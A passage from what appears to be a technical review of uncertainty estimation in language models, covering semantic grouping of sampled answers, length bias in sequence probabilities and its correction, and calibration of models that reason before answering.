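This is never higher than the sequence risk, because the most likely sequence belongs to one of the sets. Aichberger and colleagues derive this version too, but they know of no way to estimate it from a single output. In practice, a system samples several answers, groups them by meaning, often with a second language model, and uses the share of answers in the largest group. Their results on full sentences fit the example. Discrete semantic entropy, which also groups answers by meaning, beat the greedy score on three of the six models, with the largest gap on the tuned Llama 70B (60.0% against 56.2%).

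Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the share of sampled answers in the largest group is calibrated. They drew 50 answers per question in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Pretrained models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, it could lower its cross-entropy by shifting probability away from all wordings of that meaning. Pretraining should make an improvement this simple, but only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, since it has to adjust the first token before it has generated anything. They prove the link between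 calibration and the absence of such improvements. They assume that pretraining makes these improvements, and the experiments support this assumption.

### Longer answers look riskier

Each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below one. At 0.95 per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a fifty-token answer 0.08, even if both are equally likely to be right. Müller and colleagues found that a related score, which multiplies confidences over the tokens of long scientific answers, fell to nearly zero whether or not the answer was correct. The answers to the hardest questions averaged about 2,400 tokens, and over that length even 0.999 per token gives a product of only 0.09.

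Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this effect. Its inverse is the perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists as a close relative of the sequence score. But averaging also dilutes a low probability on an important token. Suppose a model gives the crucial name in its answer a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.78 in a five-token answer and 0.93 in a twenty-token answer, so the longer answer scores higher even though the name is just as doubtful. The products are nearly equal, at 0.29 and 0.25. Aichberger and colleagues offer the same explanation for the seven-point drop they saw when averaging over full sentences.

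*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes a correction between these extremes. The method fits the trend of the score against length on a sample of outputs, then subtracts that trend from new scores. When quality itself varies with length, as in summarisation, the method also needs quality labels so that it removes only the part of the trend unrelated to quality.

### Models that reason before answering

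Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before their answer, so even a multiple-choice letter no longer has a straightforward MSP. Suppose a model reasons its way to B in six runs out of ten and to C in the other four, and then writes whichever letter it reached with probability 0.99. Every run has an MSP of 0.99 at the letter. Yet the model's probability of answering B, given only the question, is about 0.6, because

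$$p(\text{B}\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(\text{B}\mid x,r),$$

where $r$ runs over the possible chains of reasoning. The final MSP mostly measures how reliably the model copies down a conclusion it has already written.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) was meant to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that the probabilities were badly biased once the reasoning had named an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) avoids the last token for Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model. On two of its datasets, it interrupts the reasoning 95% of the way through, asks for a one-token answer and records the probabilities of the options at that token.

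The size of the problem depends on the model. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral ended up with nearly all the probability on one letter. The final probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out and were often at least as well calibrated as a pretrained model's. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considers several options, while that of gpt-oss and Magistral settles on one early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it.

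The rest of the reasoning may hold more information than its last token. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports much better calibration from probabilities aggregated over the whole text, often with the geometric mean, than from any single token. The geometric mean had ranked errors poorly when the answers were full sentences, but this comparison concerns calibration rather than ranking. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the chance that the model will solve the question, which the model can estimate before reasoning, from the chance that the particular answer it reached is correct. A single score conflates the two, so *CALIBER* trains the model to report both, with a separate training target for each.

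Sampling several complete runs and counting how often they reach the same answer directly estimates the sum over chains of reasoning. Of the four methods that Müller and colleagues tested on long scientific answers, only this one, with ten runs per question, gave well-calibrated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found that models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. Pretrained models became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but was often only slightly more common than the next. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which can be high even when accuracy is consistently above or below the level of agreement. For rejecting answers, such a consistent gap matters little if the threshold is set using labelled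 questions.

Agreement across runs fails as an error signal when a model makes the same mistake every time, since ten identical wrong answers give a confidence of 100%. Agreement also drops when a question is ambiguous and has more than one good answer. It depends on grouping the answers correctly, which is easy for letters and numbers but harder for open-ended text.
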